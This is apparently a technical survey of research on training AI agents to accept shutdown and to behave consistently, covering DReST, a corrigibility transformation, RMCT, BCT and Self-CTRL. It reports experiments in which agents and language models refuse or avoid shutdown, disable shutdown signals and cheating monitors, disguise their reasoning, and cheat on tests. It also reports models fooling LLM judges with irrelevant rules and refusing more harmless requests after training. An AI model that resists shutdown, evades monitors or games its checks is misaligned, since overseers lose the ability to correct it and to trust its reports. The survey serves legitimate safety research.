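Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Each board has coins and a button that delays the end of the run. In their main example, a run lasts 4 steps by default and 8 if the agent presses the button. The agents used a table of probabilities for each situation instead of a neural network, and learned by REINFORCE.

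Agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button nearly every time and collected the coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents, because each run trains the agent both in choosing a length and in collecting coins.

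In practice, a developer often won't know m, the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m and varied the value of the coin on one side from a hundredth to a hundred times the value of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the ratio was between a tenth and ten, which means the agent picked its less common length at least 11% of the time. They argue that this is random enough, because giving something up to shift the odds between lengths is just as self-defeating when the odds are already uneven.

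In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) switched to neural networks and tested agents on boards not seen in training. They trained five agents in each condition for 100 million steps, using two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness, training boards | Usefulness, new boards | Neutrality, new boards |
|---|---|---|---|
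| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On new boards, DReST raised Usefulness by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C relative to the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this improvement, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training boards, as other forms of randomness in training do. The PPO result fits this explanation, since DReST did worse than the ordinary reward on the training boards but better on the new ones.

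At least two other explanations are possible. The agents with the ordinary reward always chose one length on each board, usually the longer one if they learned what the reward favoured. Usefulness compares an agent's run only with the best run of the same length, so if short runs are easier to play perfectly, an agent that often picks them will score higher without being more skilled. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 for PPO with the ordinary reward, so the DReST agents may have been better tuned. This experiment therefore doesn't show that training for Neutrality generally improves performance.

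Neutrality carried over only partly to new boards, and it carried over better when the training boards were more varied. A Neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to picking one length about 79% of the time. PPO agents trained on 34 boards reached a Neutrality of 0.52 on new boards after 20 million steps. When the researchers added rotated, reflected and shifted copies to make 976 boards, Neutrality rose to 0.81 and Usefulness rose from 0.51 to 0.74.

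### Tests on language models

The same paper includes a small test on Llama-3.2-3B, which learned from multiple-choice descriptions of gridworlds. On 1,000 new prompts, it picked the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never picked an inferior option. The researchers then asked whether it would influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In their example, an agent that leaves the overseer alone has a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. If the agent influences the overseer, the chance of an early shutdown drops to 25%, but the agent collects only 8 coins before an early shutdown and 30 before a late one.

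Influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, although it yields fewer coins both with and without shutdown. An agent that maximizes expected coins should do it, but an agent that takes the odds of shutdown as given should not. A version of the model trained with an ordinary reward chose influence on 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST version on 47%. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned to pick between the two options at random would also choose influence about half the time.

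The team later ran a larger test that addresses this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one run of each length better than the other. They then measured the probability each model assigned to influencing its shutdown on 500 prompts of a kind it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
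|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.789 → 0.502 |
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 0.5, the value random choice would give, so they had not just become more random. Control prompts support this for Qwen, which still favoured influencing its shutdown when that improved the result for each run length, and was close to indifferent when influence left those results unchanged. Llama became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved the results for both run lengths, so it may have learned a cruder rule against influencing the shutdown time at all.

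The theory predicts that the agent never gives anything up to change when it stops, and a probability of 0.23 is well above zero. An agent that sampled its choices at that rate would have a 93% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities, although one that always took its most likely option would almost never interfere. Part of the change could come from fine-tuning on this type of question, because the comparison is with the untrained models rather than with models fine-tuned on the same prompts with an ordinary reward.

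These tests are one-step choices with the odds and payoffs written out. Cullen and colleagues name web browsing and command-line tasks as settings for future work. Those tasks would raise design questions that don't arise in the gridworlds, such as which of hundreds of possible run lengths to count as different. Sub-agents are another gap, because an agent with no preference about its own run length could still hand its work to a copy or a new program that keeps running after it stops, if doing so helped at every run length.

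Researchers disagree about whether an agent like this would be competitive. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. Thornley has argued elsewhere that the agent would behave much like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it stops, and so would be about as capable. The experiments don't settle this, because they measure performance for a given run length.

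### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defines an agent as corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid changes that its developer makes through designated channels, including shutting it down. Hudson first lets the agent refuse such changes without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing the developer from requesting them. Hudson then removes the agent's reason to refuse.

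Each action now has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts or refuses any update that arrives meanwhile. The new reward for an action is

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

where Q(s, a, refuse) is the total future reward that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a in situation s and refused all updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent gets the prediction as its reward whether it accepts or refuses, so accepting costs it nothing. It also cares only about the immediate reward. The value of the future is already inside Q, and the agent gains nothing from surviving to collect more.

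Suppose an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, discounted by 5% for each step. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request with probability 0.9. A detour of 4 extra steps lets the agent press a button that disables the tile. The table gives the value of each choice under three reward functions, with δ = 8 and, for simplicity, no discount on the reward for shutting down.

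| Choice | Original reward | Plus 128 for accepting shutdown | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.5 | 117.7 | 32.8 |
| Detour, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour, accept | 20.2 | 20.2 | 28.2 |

The original reward favours refusing shutdown. If the developer forbids refusal, the detour becomes the best choice. An extra reward of 2 for accepting shutdown would be too small, since it only raises the value of accepting on the direct route to 4.3. An extra reward of 128 is enough, but in the one case in ten where no request arrives, the agent does best to turn round and step on the tile again until one does. The transformed reward favours taking the direct route and accepting shutdown, and because its bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives, the agent has no reason to seek one.

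Hudson tested a similar board with two of these tiles, one official and one unofficial. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial signal and accept the official one. The table gives percentages over 64 training runs with both tiles active.

| Training | Accepted official shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the official signal | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 6 | 78 | 11 | 88 |
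| Payment of 2 | 6 | 78 | 11 | 86 |
| Payment of 128 | 9 | 75 | 11 | 86 |
| No ability to refuse | 0 | 0 | 63 | 48 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as possible, given that the request arrives only 90% of the time. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the signal instead, as the theory predicts. But the agents offered a large reward for shutdown did not seek it and mostly refused it, although accepting would have earned them far more reward. All the agents had first practised on 512 episodes in which shutdown was refused. The large reward came only when a request arrived and the agent accepted it, while δ came with every accepting action. The table probably reflects how quickly agents learn from each reward as much as which behaviour each reward eventually favours.

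Signal-seeking did appear in a second experiment, where agents collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. With a large reward bonus for accepting updates, agents next to a ripe fruit often ignored it and went after a supervised one to receive the update. Otherwise, the bonus worked nearly as well as the transformation. On boards with plenty of fruit, agents accepted 96% of updates with the bonus and 98% with the transformation.

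Hudson's design needs a neural network to predict what would happen if the agent refused an update, even though training teaches the agent to accept. Hudson proposes that an accepting action take effect only with some probability, which falls throughout training, so that the network still sees what happens without an update. The transformation also doesn't discourage ways of blocking updates that lose the agent no reward, so the developer has to make sure that interference always reduces the reward. Hudson offers an extension for sub-agents, which penalises creating agents that are not corrigible themselves, but it assumes that the developer can list the actions that create them.

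### Accepting shutdown while gaming the task

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models without any training, by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could only pass by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the model could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The share of responses that tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

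The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks. This is expected, because the transformation keeps the original goal and removes only the reason to resist correction. The result also shows that a reward for one behaviour can succeed while the accompanying task reward fails. DReST also combines these two kinds of reward. The part that concerns length is hard to get wrong because the steps in a run are easy to count, but c/m is only as good as the developer's measure of success.

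Hudson's tasks could not be passed honestly, but frontier models also game tasks that they could solve properly. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score.

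The cheating was common enough to make the main result unusable. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. It adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

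### A differentiable version of Neutrality

Neutrality is a function of the agent's probabilities, so a developer could try to put it directly in the loss. Thornley and colleagues mention maximising a weighted sum of Usefulness and Neutrality as an alternative to DReST, and Cullen and colleagues still list it as future work. No published work appears to compare DReST with a differentiable penalty, so the rest of this section is analysis rather than a report of results.

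The penalty is easy to write when the agent makes one choice from a list, as in the language-model tests. Let p be the probability of a long run, which we get by adding up the probabilities of the long options, and let u be the even split. The obvious penalty is KL(p ‖ u), which equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of a long run is

p(1 − p) × log( p/(1 − p) )

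Qwen started with a probability p = 0.995 of picking the long run. At that value the gradient of KL(p ‖ u) is only 0.026, so the penalty would hardly move a model that most needs to change. Reversing the order to KL(u ‖ p) gives a gradient of p − ½, or 0.495. DReST also has trouble at this value of p, because the model would never pick the short run in 85% of series of 32 runs, and those series contain no comparison between lengths.

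The reversed penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on a dataset in which half the answers choose a short run and half choose a long one. If the developer also knows the best option of each length, the target probabilities are ½ for each of those two options and 0 for all others, and one loss trains both Neutrality and Usefulness. When the prompt states the payoffs, as it does here, a developer may not need reinforcement learning.

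A multi-step task is harder, because P(l) is then the sum of the probabilities of all the runs of length l. Cullen and colleagues point out that computing it means multiplying out the agent's choices and the environment's responses, which is practical in a gridworld but not in a large environment. This is the same obstacle that Mohri, Schneider and Wu faced with reasoning traces. Applying their derivation to Neutrality, with natural logarithms, gives

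∇Neutrality = E[ − log P(L) × ∇log p(run) ]

where L is the length of the sampled run. So the gradient of the penalty turns into a policy gradient with a bonus for rare lengths, which is very close to what DReST already does.

We can make the connection more exact. If the agent always collects the maximum and b is close to 1, the expected total reward for a DReST series of n runs is approximately

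n − |log b| × n(n − 1)/2 × ( Σ P(l)² − 1/k )

For the agent in the earlier table that always chose the long run, this gives 3.68, while the exact value is 3.70. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent runs have the same length, and it is lowest when all lengths are equally likely. DReST therefore comes close to optimising a smooth measure of evenness, which it estimates by counting repeats. Counting repeated pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the sum of squares, whereas the logarithm of an observed frequency is biased, as Mohri showed.

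A developer might instead penalise each decision separately, but the right target probability of stopping would change from step to step. Suppose an agent can stop after any of five steps. If it stops with probability ½ at each of the first four, half of its runs end after one step, and its Neutrality is 1.88 bits out of a possible 2.32. To make the five lengths equally likely, it has to stop with probability 1/5 at the first step, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. To write a penalty with these targets, the developer would need to know in advance which lengths are possible. In a task with tools, those depend partly on what the tools return.

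## Using reinforcement learning to train for consistency

DReST balances an agent's run lengths by counting how often each one occurs. Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), published by Imran and colleagues in June 2026, also uses counting, but to make a model consistent across prompts. It measures how often the model shows some behaviour on two versions of an input and rewards the rollouts that bring the two rates together. Self-CTRL, from the same month, rewards a model when its account of its own behaviour matches what it does.

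### How RMCT sets the reward

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes in two versions, one with a cue towards a wrong answer and one without. The developer samples N responses to each. A program reads the chosen option and records T = 1 if the response picked the cued answer and T = 0 if it didn't. Let m be the share of responses with T = 1 when the cue is present, and m₀ the share when it is absent. Each response to the cued version earns

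reward = −(m − m₀) × (T − m)

With the rates of 0.40 and 0.05 from the earlier example, the gap is 0.35. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Since 40% of the responses lose 0.21 and 60% gain 0.14, the average is zero, so the reward already includes a baseline.

If the rate with the cue fell to 0.02, the signs would flip, and following the cue would earn a positive reward until the rate was back at 0.05. A fixed penalty for picking the cued answer would still apply below 0.05, so it could teach the model to avoid whatever its user suggests.

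Responses to the question without the cue set the target but receive no reward. The target can still drift during training, as it can with a stop-gradient. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that keeps each reference rate at its starting value, but they didn't need it. In their data, the cued option is a randomly chosen wrong answer, and nothing in the question without the cue singles it out.

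### The penalty behind the reward

Averaging T × ∇log p(y) over the model's responses gives ∇m, by the identity behind every policy gradient, and ∇log p(y) averages to zero. The expected update is therefore

E[ reward × ∇log p(y) ] = −(m − m₀) × ∇m = −∇ ½(m − m₀)²

with m₀ held constant. So RMCT performs gradient descent on a consistency penalty, which is half the squared difference between the two rates. Backpropagation alone can't supply this gradient, because m is a sum over every response that ends in the cued answer.

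The penalty and the rewards give the same update. The derivative of m with respect to the log-odds of following the cue is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the penalty gives an update of −0.35 × 0.24 = −0.084. The rewards give 0.40 × (−0.21) × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.14 × (−0.40) = −0.084.

This is exact only if m is the true rate. Imran and colleagues note that using the measured rate adds a bias of order 1/N. With N = 128, the bias in this example is about 0.3%, which is negligible. Small samples are more of a problem for rare behaviours. With 8 rollouts, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 0.125. If the target is 0.05, any measured rate above zero is too high, so training pushes the behaviour's rate down. A measured rate of zero gives no push, because every reward is then zero. Training would therefore drive the behaviour towards zero even if its true rate started at the target.

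The usual GRPO formula, described in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can also change the objective. Imran and colleagues put the responses to both versions of a question in one group and say they normalise as usual. If they used this formula, the division cancels the size of the gap. The rewards of −0.21 and +0.14 become about −1.73 and +1.15, and they would be almost the same if the reference rate were 0.39 instead of 0.05. The update still points the right way, but it doesn't shrink as the rates converge, so sampling noise near the target would keep causing full-sized updates. Leaving out the division would restore the squared penalty.

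### Choosing what to match

RMCT needs a set of related inputs and a way to classify each response, but it doesn't need a clean version of the input. This matters when nobody can remove the unwanted feature, for example when a model behaves differently in different languages. A developer can instead pull the rate of the behaviour on each input towards the average for the set, or towards the lowest rate in it. Imran and colleagues also extend the reward to behaviours with several possible values, by treating each value as its own yes-or-no behaviour and adding up the rewards. They tested only the simplest case, with one reference and a yes-or-no behaviour.

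The classifier determines what the model becomes consistent about. If a cue moves the model from the right answer to a wrong answer that the cue didn't suggest, the rate of picking the cued answer doesn't change, so RMCT does nothing.

In earlier work, *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards responses to equivalent prompts for having similar entropy, which it uses as a proxy for how much information they contain. Two recommendations can have the same entropy and contradict each other, so this reward doesn't measure whether they agree. The method also rewards informative answers, but that doesn't make the answers agree.

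### RMCT against BCT

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B with RMCT and with BCT, which fine-tunes a model to give the same response when a cue is present as it gave without one. Training used one kind of cue, a short argument for a wrong option, which the prompt attributes to someone else. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with this cue and five others, including a stated preference for one option, worked examples with wrong answers, and a wrong answer planted in an earlier turn.

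They counted the model as following the cue on a question if it picked the cued answer with the cue present but not without it. They then checked whether the model's response mentioned the cue on the questions where it followed it. The table shows the direction of each change from the untrained model.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT OSS, BCT | GPT OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trained cue | falls most | falls | falls most | falls |
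| Follows the untrained cues, on average | falls | falls equally | no significant change | falls |
| Mentions the trained cue when following it | falls sharply | no significant fall | falls sharply | falls |
| Mentions the untrained cues when following them | falls sharply | no significant fall | falls sharply | rises |

BCT did better on the cue used in training. RMCT did as well or better on the other five, and mostly left the model as open about the cues as before. BCT's failure on the planted answer lowered its average on GPT OSS. When Imran and colleagues trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, the results were broadly similar.

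The questions are so hard that some of the measured cue-following is due to chance. Accuracy without a cue never rose above about 18%. A model that guessed at random among five options would appear to follow the cue on 16% of questions, since it would have a 0.2 probability of picking the cued answer the first time and a 0.8 probability of picking something else the second time. Imran and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It adds noise to both methods, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

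The two methods also need very different amounts of data and sampling. RMCT used 64 questions and sampled 16,384 responses, or 256 per question. BCT used 2,048 questions and 2,048 ordinary instructions, with one saved response to each, or 4,096 in all. RMCT therefore needed about a thirtieth as many cued questions but four times as many responses. Multiple-choice questions are easy to produce, so this is a poor trade for sycophancy. It would be a better one where experts have to build each pair of inputs. For agents, the sampling takes a lot of time. If a task takes ten minutes, the 256 rollouts needed for one training item would take about 43 hours of agent time.

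### Why matching whole responses produces obfuscation

BCT's saved responses never mention the cue, because the model wrote them in response to prompts that didn't contain it. Training the model to reproduce these responses lowers the probability of every sentence about the cue, whether or not the cue affected the answer.

Splitting the divergence into parts shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the model mentions the cue in 60% of its responses when the cue is present, and assume for simplicity that this is unrelated to which answer it picks. The reference rate is zero, so the mentions contribute −log 0.40 = 0.92 to the KL divergence. The answers contribute 0.33 if the model picks the cued option with probability 0.40 instead of 0.05. The model could therefore remove nearly three quarters of the loss from these two features by no longer mentioning the cue, without changing any of its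 answers.

BCT seems to teach a model not to mention cues in a way that generalises more easily than teaching it not to follow them. On the untrained cues, GPT OSS followed the cue about as often after BCT as before, but mentioned it much less. This silence would be harmless if BCT also removed the cue's influence entirely, since the model would have nothing to disclose. Fine-tuning in general didn't cause the drop in mentions, because when Imran and colleagues ran BCT on two copies of the plain question as a control, the model kept mentioning cues at about its original rate.

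Another possible explanation is that training changed which questions were counted. Once a model follows cues less, more of the remaining cases are chance matches, where it would have less reason to mention the cue. But this can't explain the result for GPT OSS, whose cue-following on the untrained cues didn't fall. And on Llama, RMCT reduced cue-following by the same amount without the drop in mentions of the cue. The evidence for obfuscation under BCT looks fairly solid for these two models, but the measure counts even an oblique reference to the cue, so it may overstate what an outside monitor would have noticed before training.

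### Why scoring outcomes reduces the pressure without removing it

RMCT's reward depends only on which option the model chooses. If the model mentions the cue equally often whether or not it follows the cue, responses that mention it receive the same average reward as responses that don't.

Following the cue and mentioning it are often related, however. Suppose that 80% of the responses that follow the cue mention it, compared with 30% of those that don't follow it. With the rewards from the example, responses that mention the cue receive −0.084 on average, and those that don't mention it receive +0.084. The policy gradient therefore lowers the probability of mentioning the cue, even though the reward has no rule about mentions. In principle, training could make cue-following responses rarer without changing their content. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses,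 so lowering the probability of a sentence in one usually lowers it in others.

This may be why GPT OSS's mentions of the trained cue fell. But if a model tends to name the cue when it is about to reject it, RMCT reinforces naming it, which could explain why mentions of the untrained cues rose. Imran and colleagues don't test either explanation, but they cite earlier findings by Drori and colleagues that training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer, partly because safe-looking reasoning makes safe-looking outputs more likely and so gets reinforced along with them.

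Reasoning can also be uninformative when training has not discouraged disclosure. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models, including GPT OSS 20B, on rewards that contradicted the task. One reward favoured exceeding a stated word limit, another favoured preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's, and a third favoured code that passed some but not all of the tests. The rewards scored only the final output. By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times too much.

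The models learned a habit that their reasoning never described. This differs from the suppression that BCT causes, because these prompts contained no cue to mention. Similarly, if RMCT's classifier were wrong, the model would learn whatever the classifier rewarded, and its reasoning might give no sign of it. Yan and Hewitt improved disclosure by asking a language model to infer from scored rollouts what the reward favoured, then adding that description to the training prompts. Their two measures of monitor performance rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) rewards the reasoning directly, for affecting the answer and for allowing an outside verifier to reach the same answer. Both properties improved, with no loss of accuracy.

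A developer could also add a reward for mentioning the cue, as Imran and colleagues suggest. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. A frozen language model judges whether the answer shows the cue's effect and, separately, whether the reasoning discloses reliance on the cue. The reward penalises a mismatch in either direction, and a response that neither follows the cue nor discloses reliance on it gets zero. This conflicts with consistency if disclosed influence gets more than zero, because the model then does best by following the cue and disclosing it. A safer design with RMCT might reward any mention of the cue, including one that rejects it.

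### Reaching the same goal without rollouts

Some consistency objectives that appear to need reinforcement learning can be optimised without it. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents an objective for making models answer alike in different languages. It keeps the model close to its starting version while rewarding responses that the starting version would also give in the other language. Optimising this objective with a policy gradient would require fresh rollouts at every step and give noisy estimates.

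However, a formula gives the best policy for this objective. In its simplest form, the formula multiplies the probabilities that the starting model gives to a response and to its translation, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the model picks the first of two answers with probability 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. The products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the first answer and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the second, so the target for the first answer is 0.73 in both languages. Liu and colleagues train the model towards such targets with an ordinary supervised loss, and prove that this loss has the same optimum as the original objective. The training used no labelled answers and raised Qwen2.5-14B's consistency score on a multilingual exam from 68.6 to 79.2. Its accuracy rose by 4.0 points in English and 9.6 in the other languages. Qwen3-14B's consistency score rose by only 2.7 points.

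The method works because the model can compute the probability of a translated response and the benchmarks supply a short list of candidate answers. RMCT has no such list because its target concerns a rate over all the responses the model might write.

### Self-CTRL: matching what a model says to what it does

Pres and colleagues applied consistency to a model's descriptions of itself. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct states that it won't produce content that promotes discrimination. In a separate conversation, a user asks it to search university applications for minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The model offers to help, which conflicts with its stated rule.

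Self-CTRL samples a rule and a response separately, so that neither can refer to the other, and a scoring procedure rates how well they fit. *Explanation training* keeps the behaviour and rewards rules that describe it, *behaviour training* keeps the rule and rewards responses that follow it, and a developer can mix the two. When Self-CTRL scores a batch of candidate rules, it compares them all with the model's single most likely response. This saves computation but ignores how often the model does something else. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time could get the maximum score for the rule that it always refuses. RMCT measures this kind of difference.

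When the rule is written in plain English, the score is the probability that a language-model judge assigns to "yes". The judge reads sampled text, so gradients can't flow from the score back to the model being trained. Reinforcement learning is the natural way to train on this score, though a developer could instead fine-tune the model on its highest-scoring samples.

### The coin experiment

Pres and colleagues first tested the idea on a task that needs no judge. They taught Llama to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The training data included sequences of flips for every coin but stated the probability for only half of them. They then tested whether the model could report how biased the other coins were.

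Explanation training scored each probability the model stated by how well it predicted the model's own flips. For a sequence with 70% heads, stating 0.7 scores −0.61 per flip, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. Stating the true rate always scores higher than giving a vague or exaggerated answer.

They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than giving every coin the average bias. On the 40 coins used for consistency training, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins held out of that training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 for a model that had been told the true probabilities of the other 90. The researchers used only ten held-out coins and one random seed, so the last two figures may be close partly by luck.

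This task may not need reinforcement learning either. The stated probability is only a few tokens long, so a developer could multiply the score of each likely value by the probability the model gives it, add up the results, and differentiate the sum. CIPR does the same with a short list of tools.

### Rules about refusing requests

The main experiment used 756 requests that test a model's safety principles, grouped into categories such as privacy and hate speech. For each category, the model had to write a two- or three-sentence rule for what it would refuse, what it would write, and under what conditions. Pres and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an outside auditor of the trained models. It read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. It also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The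 researchers tested safety with harmful requests from HarmBench and took harmless requests from WildChat.

In the table, the gain from reading the rule is the auditor's improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. A negative gain means the rule made the auditor's predictions worse.

| Training | Refused when the rule implied refusal | Gain from reading the rule | HarmBench failures | Harmless requests refused |
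|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% | 1% to 3% |
| Explanation | 92% | 0.81 | – | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Explanation training raised the auditor's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. On the borderline requests, it raised the auditor's accuracy with the rule from about 71% to about 95%. Behaviour training reduced HarmBench failures from 15.0% to 0.5%. No single model achieved both the 92% and the 0.5%, but training both explanations and behaviour came close, with 91% prediction success and 3.5% HarmBench failures.

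Behaviour training also made the model refuse about 10% of harmless requests. The paper gives the rate before this training as 1% in one place and implies 3% in another. Pres and colleagues call the increase small, but a developer of a general assistant might disagree.

It is also unclear how much the stated rule contributed to behaviour training. A comparison model trained on scores from a judge that saw no rule did slightly better on the auditor's tests than the model trained to follow its rules. Pres and colleagues suggest that following a sampled rule may sometimes make the reward too narrow. Untrained rules are also vague, so obeying them mostly makes the model more cautious in general. After behaviour training, the auditor correctly predicted 78.5% of the borderline responses without the rule, up from 73%, and reading the rule made its predictions worse.

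### How a model could game the judge

The simplest way for a model to be consistent is to refuse every request and say that it will. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues add a reward for engaging with requests and continue training on ordinary instructions. In early versions, models also drifted towards stating the same principle, "be safe", in every category, and nearly any response can be read as fitting that principle. The researchers then asked for specific criteria and replaced the single judge with a jury of eight, each with a different moral outlook. They expected jurors to disagree about how to apply a vague rule but agree about a precise one.

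The published examples suggest that explanation training raised the jury's score in another way, by leading the model to state rules that had little to do with the request. In the university case, the trained model still offered to read the applicants' statements, but its rule for that category now ruled out suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The score went from 0 to 1. The jurors accepted this rule even though they had been instructed to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request. Other examples follow the same pattern. When asked how it handles questions about its identity and human control over AI, the model said it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems.

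Rules that name only severe harms are true but consistent with almost anything the model does, because they forbid only things it already refuses. They also make part of the audit easier, because the auditor then writes requests about severe harms, which the model reliably refuses. Some of the rise from 36% to 92% may therefore come from rules that were narrowed to these easy cases. The improvement on the 400 borderline requests is better evidence, because the auditor wrote those without seeing any rule. Even there, a rule that mentions only extreme cases could help just by leading the auditor to expect compliance. That is useful information about a permissive model, but it doesn't fully describe which requests the model refuses.

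The jury's eight members are the same Llama model with different instructions, so a phrase that misleads one may well mislead the others. Pres and colleagues found it hard to make jurors apply the stated rule instead of their own assessment of whether a response was good, and they think larger judges would help. They also used the jury's validation scores to choose which version of each model to keep, which favours any version that had learned to exploit the jury. Using Gemini for the final tests was a sensible safeguard. The jury rated behaviour training as a clear improvement in consistency, but the trained model refused only 62% of the requests that Gemini judged the model's rules to exclude.

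A judge also has little evidence for comparing rules if the model rarely varies its behaviour. Qwen3-8B complied with most of the training requests, so vague and specific rules scored equally well. Its consistency score started high and rose to about 0.8, but the auditor learned little from the model's rules. Adding requests near the boundary between what the model accepts and refuses should help, though Pres and colleagues left this for future work.

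RMCT avoided these problems because a program could read the chosen option from each response. Many agent behaviours, such as misleading a user about whether a task is finished, would need a judge to set T. The model could then narrow the gap between the two measured rates by changing its wording on the perturbed input so that the judge no longer recognised the behaviour. A developer could check for this by having people label a sample of responses to both versions of the input, before and after training, and comparing the judge's error rates on each.

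## Weighing the constraint against the task

A model that rewords its answers to get past a judge can satisfy a constraint without behaving any better. Even when the measurement is accurate, a model can satisfy a constraint by getting worse at its task. The penalty weight λ should balance the constraint against the task, but its effect depends heavily on the rest of the training set-up.

### What the penalty weight does

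The weight λ sets how much the consistency loss counts relative to the task loss. If λ is 2, lowering the consistency loss by 0.01 offsets a 0.02 increase in task loss. A model that can do the task perfectly on every version of an input usually doesn't face this trade-off, because the right behaviour is also consistent. The trade-off appears when the model can't do this, or when the target behaviour is itself imperfect.

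Suppose the weather agent's target is a frozen copy that calls the forecast tool with probability q = 0.6, and that calling the tool is always right and earns a reward of 1. Let p be the probability that the agent calls the tool under its new name. The p that maximises p − λ KL(p ‖ q) satisfies

log( p/(1 − p) ) = log( q/(1 − q) ) + 1/λ

With λ = 0.1, the agent calls the tool almost every time. The rate falls to 80% with λ = 1 and 62% with λ = 10, so a large weight makes the agent copy its target's mistakes.

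The weights in the studies above range from 0.0001 for Irpan and colleagues' activation penalty to 1 in most of Xie and colleagues' experiments. These weights are hard to compare because each depends on the units of the task loss and the penalty.

In the earlier decision, the agent calls the tool with probability 0.6 and the target is 0.9. The penalty's gradient in the logit for calling has a magnitude of 0.430, or 0.0086 after multiplying by 0.02, the larger of Tajdini and colleagues' two weights. If only a correct call earns a reward, GRPO's normalised rewards push the same logit with a strength of 0.49, nearly 60 times as much. But some implementations average the task loss over every token in a response. In a 100-token response, this would reduce the task's push on this decision to 0.0049, less than the penalty's. The same weight λ can therefore make the penalty a tie-breaker or the main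 influence on a decision.

Tajdini and colleagues kept both weights fixed in all their ablations, so their results don't show when more consistency would start to cost accuracy.

### Policies that give up on the task

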